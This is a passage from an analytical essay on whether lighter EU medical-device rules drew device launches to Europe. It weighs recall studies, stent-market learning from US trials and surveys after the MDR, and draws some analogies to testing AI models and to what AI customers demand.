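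The lags between European and US approval bear more directly on arbitrage than the recall rate does, because arbitrage concerns where companies launch and why, while a recall rate measures how often devices were later recalled. Devices launched first in Europe could have been safe or dangerous whether or not companies chose Europe for its rules. The lags come close to showing what would happen if two jurisdictions had the same rules. When the FDA asked for little more evidence than Europe did, the gap between the two approvals nearly vanished, which a general preference for Europe would not explain.

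The comparison is imperfect because the devices that need PMA are also newer and riskier. A company might want to try such a device in a small market with a few expert surgeons, whatever the rules. If that were the whole explanation, the close match between the delay and the time needed to meet the FDA's requirements would be a coincidence, but it could explain some of the 36 months.

Most of the 206 devices approved in both places did not face that requirement. Only 21%, or about 43 devices, went through a new PMA. Another 37% needed a supplement to an existing PMA, which covers changes to an approved device. 510(k) accounted for 40%, and 2% had an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. This may be why the United States was first to approve as many as 77 devices, even though Europe had a reputation as the easier market.

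A lag between approvals also does not show that a company applied in Europe first. It might have started both applications on the same day and begun selling in each market once it had approval there. Review would still have caused the staggered launch, but the company would not have needed a plan to avoid the FDA, only a decision not to wait for it, as the arithmetic in the earlier example suggests.

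Two of the industry studies reviewed by Kramer and colleagues put the FDA's average PMA review at about 17 months and, after 2007, at 27 months. Both figures are shorter than the 36-month lag, although the samples differ. The rest of the time must have gone mainly on gathering evidence before the company applied. Wild and colleagues compared that evidence with what was available in Europe. Because notified bodies kept their files secret, the comparison used assessments that an Austrian institute had made soon after the CE mark, when hospitals wanted to be paid for using the devices. At that point most devices had case series without a control group or small randomised trials, whereas the FDA usually had a large randomised trial. For one replacement heart valve, the Austrian institute found ten case series of 8 to 86 patients in 2008, while the American approvals of two such valves in 2014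 rested on randomised trials of 560 and 656 patients. Hiring more FDA reviewers could therefore remove only part of the lag.

An approval date is also a poor measure of how many patients get a device. RAPS's *Study* describes work by the FDA's Basu and Hassenplug, who added the time public insurers took to agree to pay to the time before approval. They concluded that innovative high-risk devices reached American patients about as soon as patients in the four largest European markets, or sooner. One pacemaker was reimbursed after 14 months in the United States, 38 in France and 73 in Italy. Hwang told TCTMD that doctors in Europe hardly used devices approved before a clinical trial until the results were out. If so, the gap between European and American approval dates overstates both what Europeans gained from early approval and the risk they ran.

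### Does lighter review explain the recalls?

Only 11 of the 77 US-first devices had an alert or recall. Ten more would have raised the rate to 27% and erased the crude gap. A handful of missed notices or unusual products could therefore change the result, so it matters whether the study's design favoured one group over the other.

The study's sample includes only devices with a CE mark, so it can miss American devices that failed early but not European ones. Suppose an American company launches a device at home in 2004, learns within a year that it harms patients and abandons it. The company never applies for a CE mark, so the device never enters the study. A European device with the same history stays in the sample and counts as a recall. The search for press releases may also have picked up some companies more than others, since a start-up that needs investors has a strong reason to announce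 a CE mark, whereas a large manufacturer may not bother. The model's control for company size should reduce this second problem, but it can't correct the first because the missing devices aren't in the data.

Experience in the first market also matters. By the time a US-first device arrived in Europe, its maker might already have corrected a loose connector or rewritten the instructions for surgeons. An EU-first device had these problems in Europe, where the study could record them. Whichever market went first would then have had more alerts, even if the two reviews had been equally good. Hwang and colleagues partly accept this, noting that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. The effect should be strongest where the head start was long. For moderate-risk devices it was typically one month, which leaves hardly any time to learn. If the effect explains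 much of the difference in alerts, common standards would only make it less predictable which country bore the danger of going first, without removing that danger.

Another selection effect would instead make the EU-first devices look safer. The 129 that reached America had to satisfy the FDA as well as European reviewers, so they should have been safer than the average device with a CE mark. Their estimated alert rate was still almost three times that of the US-first devices.

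Novelty is the most serious rival explanation. New kinds of device fail more often, and they also launch first in Europe because the FDA demands long trials for them. American figures show that recall rates can mislead when devices differ in risk. In a report for the trade association AdvaMed, the Battelle Memorial Institute found serious recalls for 0.16% of devices cleared through 510(k) and 0.85% of those with PMA, the stricter route. The PMA rate was about five times as high, presumably because PMA devices such as pacemakers and heart valves can injure people in more ways than the products that go through 510(k).

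The study's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap novelty could explain. If 70 of its 75 major innovations launched in Europe first, a major innovation were three times as likely as another device to have an alert, and review made no difference, the 73 devices with alerts would divide into about 59 in the EU-first group (25% of that group) and 14 in the US-first group (18%). The actual division was 62 and 11. These deliberately strong assumptions therefore reproduce more than half of the crude gap. The study's model controlled for regulatory pathway, which captures some of the difference in risk. Its listed controls did not include novelty, and one pathway can cover both a first-of-its-kind implant and a modest redesign.

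Safety problems with EU-first devices were also probably missed more often, which would make these devices look safer than they were. The FDA keeps a public database of recalls, while the EU had no central public register. All the US-first devices in the study were sold in both markets, so a problem in either could come to light, but the 103 Europe-only devices depended on the European system alone. British regulators posted 62 field safety notices, the warnings that manufacturers send to users, in 2006 and 757 in 2010, according to a study that Kramer and colleagues review. Given this twelvefold rise in four years, many earlier problems had probably gone unpublished, including some with EU-first devices.

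American reporting also has flaws. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis that found more than 1.2 million reports of device problems filed after the legal deadline. Over 400,000 of them came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

Devices that launched in Europe first probably did have more problems, but these points weaken the case that lighter review was the cause. Some of the additional problems would have occurred wherever the devices launched, because they were newer and there was less experience with them. The study cannot show how many a stricter European review would have prevented.

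A better test would follow every device from its first sale anywhere, match products of similar novelty, and count patients as well as devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, published in 2025, still repeats the association between earlier European approval and recalls, and notes that the EU makes little device data public. The test would be difficult to run for European devices without a record of which were on sale and how many patients received them.

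### What a recall can measure

For regulators, a recall can be a software update, a corrected label or a request that doctors watch patients more closely, even if no one returns the product. A count of recalls gives the same weight to a single faulty batch as to a device in millions of homes. In the United States, 70 serious recalls from 2004 to 2006 covered more than 28 million units, of which about 12 million were insulin pumps and blood glucose meters.

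A recall also requires someone to notice a problem. Kramer and colleagues give the example of Sprint Fidelis, an FDA-approved wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some of the wires broke. The FDA received 679 reports about the device while it was on the American market, but they varied in quality and were lost among the many reports on other devices. The manufacturer, Medtronic, recalled it in October 2007, three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases. If those doctors had been less attentive, the device would have looked safer for longer. Kramer and colleagues conclude that recall rates alone cannot show whether a regulatory system works.

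Many recalls result from problems a reviewer could not have seen beforehand, such as a factory contaminating a batch years after approval. Estimates of how many recalls stem from faults that existed before launch vary widely with the devices and the definitions. The legal scholar Ralph Hall attributed 45% of the most serious American recalls in 2005–2009 to such faults. For a more recent group, the share was 72%.

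That group comes from a *JAMA* study by Mooghali and colleagues, described in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). They followed 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA had approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. The study has no European comparison group, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hwang's. The 35% cannot be compared with the earlier 27% because the devices and the definition of a recall differ. But the study shows that a device can pass the strictest American review and still have a fault that takes years to appear.

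Devices with better evidence had fewer of the most serious recalls, which the FDA calls Class I and which involve a reasonable possibility of death or serious injury. These recalls affected 33% of devices whose main study had no control group and 6% of those tested against a concurrent control group. Most other features of the devices and trials did not predict recalls, and the researchers concluded that regulators need to watch products more closely after launch. A country with strict review would therefore still see recalls, and a country that relied on another's approval would still need its own way to find out what went wrong.

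### An industry study that found no difference

A few years before Hwang's study, the Boston Consulting Group reached the opposite conclusion. In *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (2011), Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall estimated that Europe and the United States each had about 21 serious recalls a year between 2005 and 2009, and inferred that Europe's earlier approvals did not reduce safety. AdvaMed, which represents device makers and wanted faster American approvals, paid for the work.

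The American figure came from the FDA's public records, but the consultants had to estimate the European one. They began with 1,412 reports that national authorities had sent to the European Commission about serious safety problems, and could examine notices for 849 of them. After setting aside diagnostic tests and radiology, two reviewers graded each remaining notice on the FDA's scale, and 102 appeared to be severe. Of these, 17 turned out not to be recalls. Where the FDA had graded the same recall, the consultants adopted its grade, which moved 27 notices out of the severe class and 5 into it, leaving 63. Since they had examined only 60% of the reports, they multiplied by 1.66 to get 105, or 21 a year.

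Equal numbers of recalls mean equal safety only if about the same number of devices were in use. If Europe had 10,000 devices on the market and America had 5,000, then 105 recalls in each would mean that an American device was twice as likely to be recalled. Wolfe and Carome made this objection for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed*, calling the raw numbers meaningless without the number of devices approved, sold and used. Davis and colleagues concede in their methods section that nobody could calculate a European recall rate, because approvals were not public.

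The missing denominator could favor Europe. Kramer and colleagues point out that Europe approved more devices, so similar numbers of recalls would imply a lower recall rate there, as the consultants also suggested. Kramer and colleagues had other doubts: the two sides may have set different thresholds for a recall, Europe had no central reporting system, and nobody could check the factor of 1.66.

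The two totals also overlap, since at least 23 of Europe's serious recalls matched a Class I recall in the United States. A device recalled in both places adds one to each total, however strict its original review was, which makes the totals more similar.

Wolfe and Carome's best point is that an annual count of recalls does not show how long patients were exposed to a fault. The consultants found that European authorities posted recall notices about three weeks earlier than American ones on average. But if a device had been on sale in Europe for three years longer, Europeans had still been exposed to the fault for almost three years longer. Wolfe and Carome are less fair when they complain that the consultants did not describe how they graded severity, because the report lists the criteria, with examples such as death, severe infection and major repeat surgery.

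Hwang's study is better evidence about arbitrage because it compares devices by where they launched and accounts for how long each was on the market. BCG compared two whole markets, where most products were not new and had launched at about the same time in both. An extra risk confined to a few dozen novel implants could easily go unnoticed in those totals.

### The FDA's twelve devices

In 2012 an internal FDA report described 12 types of device that Europe had approved and the United States had not, and that the agency considered unsafe or ineffective. Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) lists them, including a breast implant, a drug-coated stent, a robotic drill for the thigh bone, a glucose sensor and a breast cancer detector. Some entries cover many brands, and the one for dermal fillers covers more than 160 products. The FDA argued that limited testing in Europe could fail to reveal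 that a device was dangerous or ineffective, according to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012).

Congress was then debating the fees that device makers pay the FDA, and industry lobbyists were citing Europe as the model for faster approval. Fierce Biotech's *FDA trashes European regulatory process* called the FDA's report a counter-lobbying effort. In Gaffney's (2012) *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective*, William Maisel, the deputy director for science at the FDA's device centre, defended it as an answer to questions about the data the agency demands, saying, "This is the evidence." The agency decided not to distribute the report widely, according to Citeline's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight*.

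The FDA hand-picked its cases, choosing devices that had gone wrong in Europe and that it had not approved itself. Such a list can show that these failures happen, but not how often. It leaves out the devices that Europeans received early and benefited from, as well as devices like Sprint Fidelis that failed after the FDA approved them. Ralph Jugo, an industry consultant, looked at his own selection of cases, the five devices in his small sample that Europe had approved and the FDA had rejected. He found no safety problems reported by British, French or German authorities, but this is also weak evidence because those authorities published so little.

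Individual cases can still show how a lighter review lets a poor product through. PleuraSeal was a sealant that surgeons applied to the lung after an operation to stop air leaks. Its maker, Covidien, obtained the CE mark and launched it in Europe in 2007. The company then ran a randomised trial there, in which 62 patients received the sealant and 59 had their lungs closed in the standard way. Significantly fewer patients in the sealant group had air leaks after surgery. Encouraged by this result, Covidien began a larger testing programme in the United States to support an application to the FDA.

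The interim results did not confirm the benefit, and Covidien stopped the American trial and recalled the product from Europe. Canada's health ministry recorded the reason in October 2010 as more persistent air leaks than expected and inconsistent effectiveness, according to ICIJ's *Recall of PLEURASEAL LUNG SEALANT SYSTEM*, an entry in a database kept by investigative journalists. In a response to Cohen and Billingsley's *Europeans are left to their own devices* (2011), a Covidien employee wrote that surgeons had used the sealant in thousands of European cases without any reported safety or quality problem, and that differences in how they applied it might explain the results.

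If that account is right, nobody in Europe had reported an injury, but surgeons there had spent about three years using a product that may not have worked. Covidien withdrew the sealant from Europe because of a trial it was running for the FDA, which required evidence of effectiveness when Europe did not. If Covidien had never tried to enter the American market, PleuraSeal might have stayed on sale in Europe without a recall. This complicates the use of recalls as a measure of safety. An EU-first device whose maker later seeks American approval faces a second round of testing, which may itself produce some of the extra recalls in Hwang's study. PleuraSeal was not among those recalls, because lung sealants fall outside the three fields the study covered.

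The Zephyr valve, another device on the list, is a small implant that blocks off diseased parts of the lung in people with emphysema. Pulmonx, its manufacturer, dates the CE mark to 2003. The FDA initially rejected the valve and in 2012 cited it as an example of what European regulators let through. The agency approved it after three new randomised trials, described in Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. July 6, 2018. Gerard Criner* (2018), and the approval record of the FDA (2018) is dated 29 June of that year. By then, Europeans had had access to the valve for 15 years. Some of them had an effective treatment long before any American did. Others probably received it without benefit, because it was not until 2013 that Pulmonx reported a trial showing that doctors could predict which patients would respond.

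## What the coronary stent market shows about lighter testing

Recalls record the devices that failed badly enough for someone to act. They miss products that worked a little worse than their rivals, and they don't measure what patients gained by getting a good product early. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, weighed those gains and losses for coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used a commercial survey of 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain, which recorded each hospital's monthly use of each stent, and the price, from 2004 to 2013. Doctors choose the stents they expect to work best, so changes in use show how those expectations changed.

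### More stents, with less evidence

In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets came to Europe 10 months earlier. Drug-eluting stents, a more advanced type coated with a drug that limits scar tissue, came 17 months earlier. That gap is much shorter than the three years Hwang and colleagues found for new PMA devices, probably because these stents were later generations of a familiar product. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached America, but they made up only 23% of those European doctors implanted. A typical European hospital used eight different stents and an American one five, so the difference for a patient was smaller than the difference in the number of stents on the market.

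Europe had 109 kinds of stent over the decade and America had 21, but regulation probably does not explain all of the extra variety. Grennan and Town also looked at balloon catheters, which doctors often use to clear an artery before placing a stent and which face similar requirements in both regions. Balloons reached the two markets at about the same time, which supports the view that review caused the delay for stents. Yet Europe had 113 kinds of balloon over the same decade and America had 40, presumably because many manufacturers had no American sales force.

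Europeans knew less about the stents they received than Americans did. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents available only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. Where trials existed, the typical stent had been tested on 280 patients before entering Europe and 1,313 before entering the United States. Trials for both markets usually followed patients for 12 months, but the American ones took nine months longer overall because they had to recruit more patients. An industry survey put the cost of an American trial at $1.6 million a month.

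Trials with more patients can detect smaller differences. Suppose 8% of patients with a new stent need a repeat procedure, compared with 4% of those with an established one. If 280 patients are split evenly between the two, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about 5.5 points, so the trial could easily miss it. With 1,313 patients, the margin is about 2.6 points, and the trial would probably detect it.

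The same was true of other high-risk devices. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence on 114 devices for European regulators. None of the 30 orthopaedic implants among them had a published randomised trial when it was approved.

### How European doctors learned from American trials

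Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents within Europe, because comparing Europe with America would mix up the effect of evidence with differences in prices and medical habits. Both groups were already on sale in Europe, but manufacturers were still testing only the first in trials for the FDA. Cardiologists everywhere hear interim results at the same few conferences, so European doctors kept receiving new evidence about the first group but little about the second.

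The comparison works only if doctors had about as much to learn at the start about stents in US trials as about other stents. Stents in US trials were better on average, and doctors used them more from the beginning. But after allowing for each stent's own average, the spread in use was similar in the first month after launch, at 0.89 on a logarithmic scale for stents in US trials and 0.99 for the others. Manufacturers seem to have chosen stents for US trials because they expected them to sell well there, rather than because doctors were more or less sure about them.

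Over the next two years, use of the stents in US trials rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of examined patients who received no stent, and the spread fell by more than half, to 0.39. In the other group, use rose about 1.6-fold and the spread barely changed. Cautious doctors who are learning about a product would behave as in the first group, since their use of it settles as they become surer of its quality and rises on average because the risk has fallen.

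Grennan and Town treat the second group as flat, which slightly favors their argument. The estimated difference in growth between the groups is 0.56 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.34, so chance could account for it. A narrower comparison of 18 stents that started with similar levels of use is more convincing. Use roughly quadrupled for the eight in US trials and fell slightly for the other ten, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The fall in spread still did not differ clearly between these groups.

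Grennan and Town also tested other explanations. Use of the same stents was level from the start in America, where it should have risen slowly if new stents took time to catch on. Use of balloons in Europe grew slightly over time whether or not they were also on sale in America, and it did not become steadier. Manufacturers might also have already known which stents were good, and doctors might have taken an expensive trial as a sign of confidence. Doctors should then mainly have stopped expecting the worst from the stents in trials, but the highest and lowest levels of use moved towards the middle at about the same rate.

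One example is CoStar, a drug-eluting stent made by Conor Medsystems. It did well in trials of 87 and 149 patients and went on sale in Europe in February 2006. Its use there grew, and Johnson & Johnson bought Conor that November for $1.4 billion. In May 2007 Johnson & Johnson announced the results of an American trial with 1,675 patients, in which 8% of those with CoStar needed the same spot treated again, compared with 4% of those with a rival stent. European use collapsed and the product left the market. Johnson & Johnson had evidently not known that CoStar was inferior when it bought Conor, even though it could inspect the company's records. As with PleuraSeal, Europeans learned of the problem from a trial that their own regulators had not required.

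### What the extra evidence was worth

To put a value on this learning, Grennan and Town estimated a model in which doctors prefer stents with high expected quality but mark them down for uncertainty:

*value to the doctor = expected quality − (ρ/2) × σ² − cost of the price paid + the fit with the patient and hospital*

Here σ is the doctor's uncertainty about a stent's quality and ρ measures how much the doctor dislikes risk. Each piece of evidence makes σ smaller. With their estimates, the uncertainty about an average new stent is approximately:

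*1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × months in US trials + 0.0 × other months on sale*

The first number reflects what doctors know about new stents in general, and the second is the information from European testing. European testing therefore gave doctors as much information as almost 12 months of an American trial would. Doctors learned nothing measurable from ordinary use, but the estimate is imprecise enough that they may have learned about a quarter as fast as they would from a trial.

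The table shows the model's results as evidence accumulates, if the products on sale and their prices stay the same. The last column is the average gap between the benefit a doctor expected from the chosen stent and the benefit it delivered. The dollar values assume that a typical stent procedure is worth $5,000 to the patient.

| Testing | Uncertainty (σ) | Examined patients who get a stent | Average shortfall per stent |
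|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European tests | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| European tests and 12 months of US trials | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| European tests and 30 months of US trials | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

Without any testing, the coronary stent market would be about half its size, because doctors would choose other treatments. Testing therefore creates demand for stents, although industry often describes it purely as a cost.

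The same model implies that if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did, welfare in the European stent market would have been 6.4% lower. Europe got its stents early and then learned from trials that American rules required manufacturers to run. But those trials covered only stents whose makers wanted to enter the American market, and the results came too late for patients who had already received a poor stent.

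Grennan and Town then asked how much testing Europe should have required. Longer trials reduce uncertainty, but they also delay every new stent and make some unprofitable. Since they could not predict exactly which firms would drop out, they modeled one case in which trial costs deter no firms and another in which they deter many. In both cases, the best policy was to add 16 or 17 months to the European trials, which would have raised welfare by roughly 3–7%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy.

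Those figures leave out what Europe was already learning from American trials. When the model includes this information, the gain falls to about 1–3%, and the best extra trial length falls to 6–13 months. At the low end, the gain in total welfare is not clearly different from zero. Europe therefore had less reason to tighten its own rules as long as the United States kept strict ones. If every government reasoned this way, each would wait for another to require the trials.

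The answer also depends heavily on the product. Extra testing would have gained almost nothing if new stents had varied half as much in quality, and twice the variation would have raised the gain to 10–14%. Removing all the stents already on sale in 2004 from the model, so that patients have no older stent to fall back on, cuts the best extra trial length to 7 or 8 months. In a summary for the LSE business blog, Grennan and Town call Europe's new device rules a step in the right direction for stents but advise care in drawing wider conclusions. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers cites their study in support of premarket review for high-risk, groundbreaking products and finds the value of intensive review less clear for lower-risk or mature ones.

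### Learning after launch

Europe's doctors implanted many stents but learned almost nothing from doing so, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. A cardiologist sees only some of the patients who come back with a blocked artery, and cannot tell whether another stent would have done better.

If ordinary use had been as informative as a trial and cost nothing to study, Europe would have needed no extra testing before launch. Patients would have had new stents early, and doctors would have found the good ones quickly. Grennan and Town estimate that welfare would have been 15–18% higher than with premarket testing alone, a larger gain than any from longer trials. For the United States, with about 640,000 stent procedures in 2009, they value this gain at $576 million a year.

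This is close to an upper limit. Doctors do not choose stents at random, so a stent they reserve for the sickest patients will look worse than it is. Records and analysis also cost money. But ordinary use covers many more patients than a trial and can reveal rare problems. A country can therefore justify lighter premarket review only if it builds a system for learning from use, which Europe had not done for stents.

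AI developers have an advantage here, because a model that runs on their own servers leaves a record of what users asked and how it replied. But the record does not show whether a user followed bad medical advice and fell ill, and outsiders cannot study it unless the developer shares it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it may never learn how most people use the model.

### Both regions checked safety

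The study's most important limit when applied to AI is that Europe and the United States both required evidence that stents were safe. Manufacturers submitted similar engineering and manufacturing data in both places, but the evidence of effectiveness differed. Grennan and Town found no sign that unsafe stents had reached the European market. Their study therefore cannot show what would happen if one region dropped its safety checks, as they acknowledge.

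Safety and effectiveness are less distinct than the legal terms suggest. If twice as many patients need a second operation, one could call the stent less effective or less safe, and the FDA did not separate the two when it assessed stents. So the study provides some evidence about common, moderate harms to patients, but very little about rare disasters.

AI safety review is largely about harms that the stent model leaves out. A poor stent harms the patient the doctor is trying to help, so better information leads to better choices. But someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network harms strangers, and evidence that the model is good at this might make them want it more. The 3–7% gain is therefore not an estimate of the value of AI safety testing. The stent study is a better guide to the value of testing whether an AI tutor teaches or a diagnostic chatbot gives correct answers.

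### Would AI customers wait for evidence?

Cardiologists took about two years to settle on how much to use a new stent, but businesses that buy access to AI models settle much faster. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed three launches on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and found that use of a new model jumped and then stabilised within weeks. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended that work with data from Microsoft's cloud service. The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. An evaluation as long as a stent trial would often finish after most customers had switched to other models.

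Customers can move this quickly and still weigh evidence. A programmer can try a new model on yesterday's work and judge the result in an hour, which a cardiologist cannot do with a stent. Some buyers do hold back. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that older versions of openly published models stay in use beside newer ones. It suggests, but does not test, that companies keep a version that has passed their own checks. Those checks will catch bad code much more easily than a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

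Individuals could also act on evidence if they had it. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active chatbot users used more than one model, so most could easily abandon a bad one. But telling them about a problem may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Explicit warnings made them see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

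Information seems to work better when it is specific and people get it before they choose. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) were willing to pay for a label that revealed whether an AI system would keep their data safe. In studies with 181 developers, designers and media professionals, *RiskRAG* (2025) found that more detailed risk reports made people choose models more cautiously. These were experiments, and a company under pressure to keep up with competitors may behave differently.

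To wait as cardiologists did, AI customers would need results they could compare. American stent trials often tested a new product against a named rival and counted the same outcomes for both. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, notes that developers may describe a model as above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they tested the released version or an earlier one, when they ran the tests and who saw the results. It also asks about unreported tests, because customers learn little if they see only the successes.

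Stricter review does not guarantee publication either. Studies covered by the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found that 20% to 51% of American premarket studies of high-risk heart devices were unpublished. European doctors could learn from American stent trials because researchers presented the results in public, including bad ones such as CoStar's. A safety report that a developer sends only to the European AI Office may help the regulator, but it gives customers anywhere no reason to wait.

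## Where device makers launched after Europe tightened its rules

If lighter rules drew device launches to Europe, stricter rules should have sent some elsewhere. Europe replaced its old device rules with the stricter MDR in May 2021, and surveys since then report a move towards the United States. But most of the surveys come from trade associations that want the MDR relaxed, and they record companies' preferences more often than their actual launches.

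### What the MDR changed

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017 after several scandals, including one over Poly Implant Prothèse's use of industrial silicone in breast implants. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) describes the main changes. Manufacturers need more clinical evidence before they can sell a device. Notified bodies had to apply for a new designation under stricter requirements, which took 1,041 days on average. Panels of outside experts now give opinions on some high-risk devices. After launch, manufacturers must keep monitoring their devices and regularly report on their safety.

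Relying on studies of similar devices has also become harder. Under the MDR, a company may need a contract with a competitor to use its data for a high-risk device (*The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter), and few competitors have a reason to sign one.

New devices have had to meet Europe's tighter rules since May 2021. Devices already on sale have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their makers meet certain conditions. Any change in launch order should therefore appear among new devices, while the withdrawal of older ones is a separate effect.

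### Which market manufacturers put first

An early sign of a shift came in a 2022 report from the Boston Consulting Group and UCLA Biodesign, a university centre for medical technology. *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, describes a survey of more than 100 senior executives, whose companies had registered 105 products between 2010 and 2021. In the survey, 89% of the companies said they would prioritise American approval in future. Among those that already had a product with the CE mark, 23% planned to seek approval in Japan and China before the EU. The survey recorded plans at a single moment, so it does not show how many companies had changed their minds. A company can also prioritise American approval and still get European approval first.

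The trade association MedTech Europe asked about launch order more directly. Its *Survey Report analysing the availability of Medical Devices in 2022* (2022) found that about half of respondents either were already giving the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices or intended to do so.

In April and May 2024, the association MedTech Europe asked companies where they had preferred to get first approval before the new rules and where they preferred to get it now (*IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024*, 2024). The respondents were 138 device makers, which together had roughly 35–40% of the European device market, and 73 makers of diagnostic tests, such as blood tests for HIV. Diagnostic tests have had their own stricter regulation since May 2022.

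| Companies | Number | EU first, before | EU first, after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large device makers | 64 | 72% | 39% | 33 | 46% |
| Small and medium-sized device makers | 74 | 77% | 58% | 19 | 25% |
| Large test makers | 33 | 85% | 45% | 40 | 47% |
| Small and medium-sized test makers | 40 | 92% | 80% | 12 | 13% |

The share of device makers choosing the EU first fell by 33 percentage points among large companies and 19 among smaller ones, or about 21 of the 64 large companies and 14 of the 74 smaller ones. MedTech Europe's summary incorrectly gives these falls as percentages. Over the same period, the share choosing the United States first rose from 14% to 44% among large device makers and from 13% to 23% among smaller ones. MedTech Europe writes that a majority of the large companies now choose America, but 44% is the largest share, not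 a majority.

Small companies moved less, even though the fixed costs of certification are a greater burden for them. Discussing test makers, MedTech Europe suggests that many small companies have little choice because they are less able to sell overseas.

Companies that cannot launch elsewhere may not launch at all. *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025), a survey by the German industry organisations BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, covers 245 manufacturers that responded in the summer of 2025, 209 of them with headquarters in Germany. About 40% said that they no longer launched innovations in the EU because of the new rules. More than half of this group, or a little over a fifth of all respondents, launched them elsewhere instead, most often in the United States. The others presumably shelved their innovations or had yet to launch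 them. The survey is stronger evidence that companies withhold products from the EU than that they launch them there later, and its wording does not make clear whether a company held back one product or all of them.

### Devices withdrawn from Europe

Two studies for the European Commission had less obvious sources of bias against the MDR, but they mainly measured withdrawals. The consultancy EY surveyed 470 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024, according to *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Of the respondents, 57% said that they had reduced their range of devices and 24% that they had stopped producing devices for the EU market because of the new rules. RAPS also gives 17% for the second figure without explaining the difference. Among large companies, 69% had cut their range, compared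 with 13% of small ones. The results RAPS reports do not cover launch order.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (July 2026) surveys 152 device makers, about three-quarters of them with fewer than 250 employees. By the end of October 2025, 73 of them (48%) had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said that a device's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again. Low sales were a reason for 37, and 16 were replacing a device with a newer one. Only one mentioned a recall or safety concern.

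These answers fit the earlier calculation of when a company abandons a strict market. A ten-year-old device with few buyers may not earn back the cost of a review, even when a promising new one would. But the survey includes one clear case of a company that put America first, having sold a small number of devices in Europe under the old rules and then stopped to concentrate on the American market.

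### Weighing the surveys

The German organisations say they gathered their evidence "in support of a revision proposal". MedTech Europe presented its before-and-after figures to EU regulators in October 2024 in *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), which also called for a package of legal reforms. Respondents could guess which answers would help the campaign, and companies that were content with the MDR had less reason to take part. Companies also had to recall in 2024 what they had preferred before 2021, and frustration with the new system may have made them remember the old one more favourably.

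MedTech Europe's 2024 survey could also understate the shift, because it probably missed companies that had given up on Europe or never tried to enter it. Of the device makers it covered, 93% had already brought at least some of their products under the new rules.

Estimates of certification costs can depend heavily on who runs the survey and who answers it. In MedTech Europe's survey, certifying a device's technical file cost about €3.6 million on average, almost all of it for the manufacturer's own staff. In the Austrian institute's survey, the average direct cost of a product certificate was about €195,000 and the median was €100,000. Its respondents were smaller, and some may have left out staff time, but an eighteenfold gap between the averages is a good reason not to base policy on either.

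The figures on patents and market growth are also mixed. In the German survey, 22% of companies reported fewer patent applications in the EU and 4% reported more. But according to the European Commission, patent applications for medical devices rose by 19% between 2017 and 2024, and the European market grew by an average of 6% a year over the past decade. The Commission's figures do not suggest that the industry has collapsed, but they are consistent with a change in launch order, because a company can patent an implant in Europe and sell it there years after launching it in America.

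None of these surveys counts actual first approvals, which would be the best test. The Commission writes that first market entry is increasingly shifting to other regions, particularly the United States, but it relies on the EY study, position papers and responses to a public call for evidence. The Austrian survey comes closer to a count. By October 2025, 86 manufacturers had MDR certificates covering 49,671 devices, counted by catalogue number. Of these, 3,121 had never had a CE mark before, and the manufacturers classed 16 as truly novel. New devices still reach Europe, but without a matching figure from before 2021, the survey can't show whether fewer do.

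Better data should soon be available. Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to register new models in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, before selling them. Researchers could match these entries with the FDA's records, as Hwang and colleagues did with announcements of CE marks, and compare launch dates for devices of similar risk.

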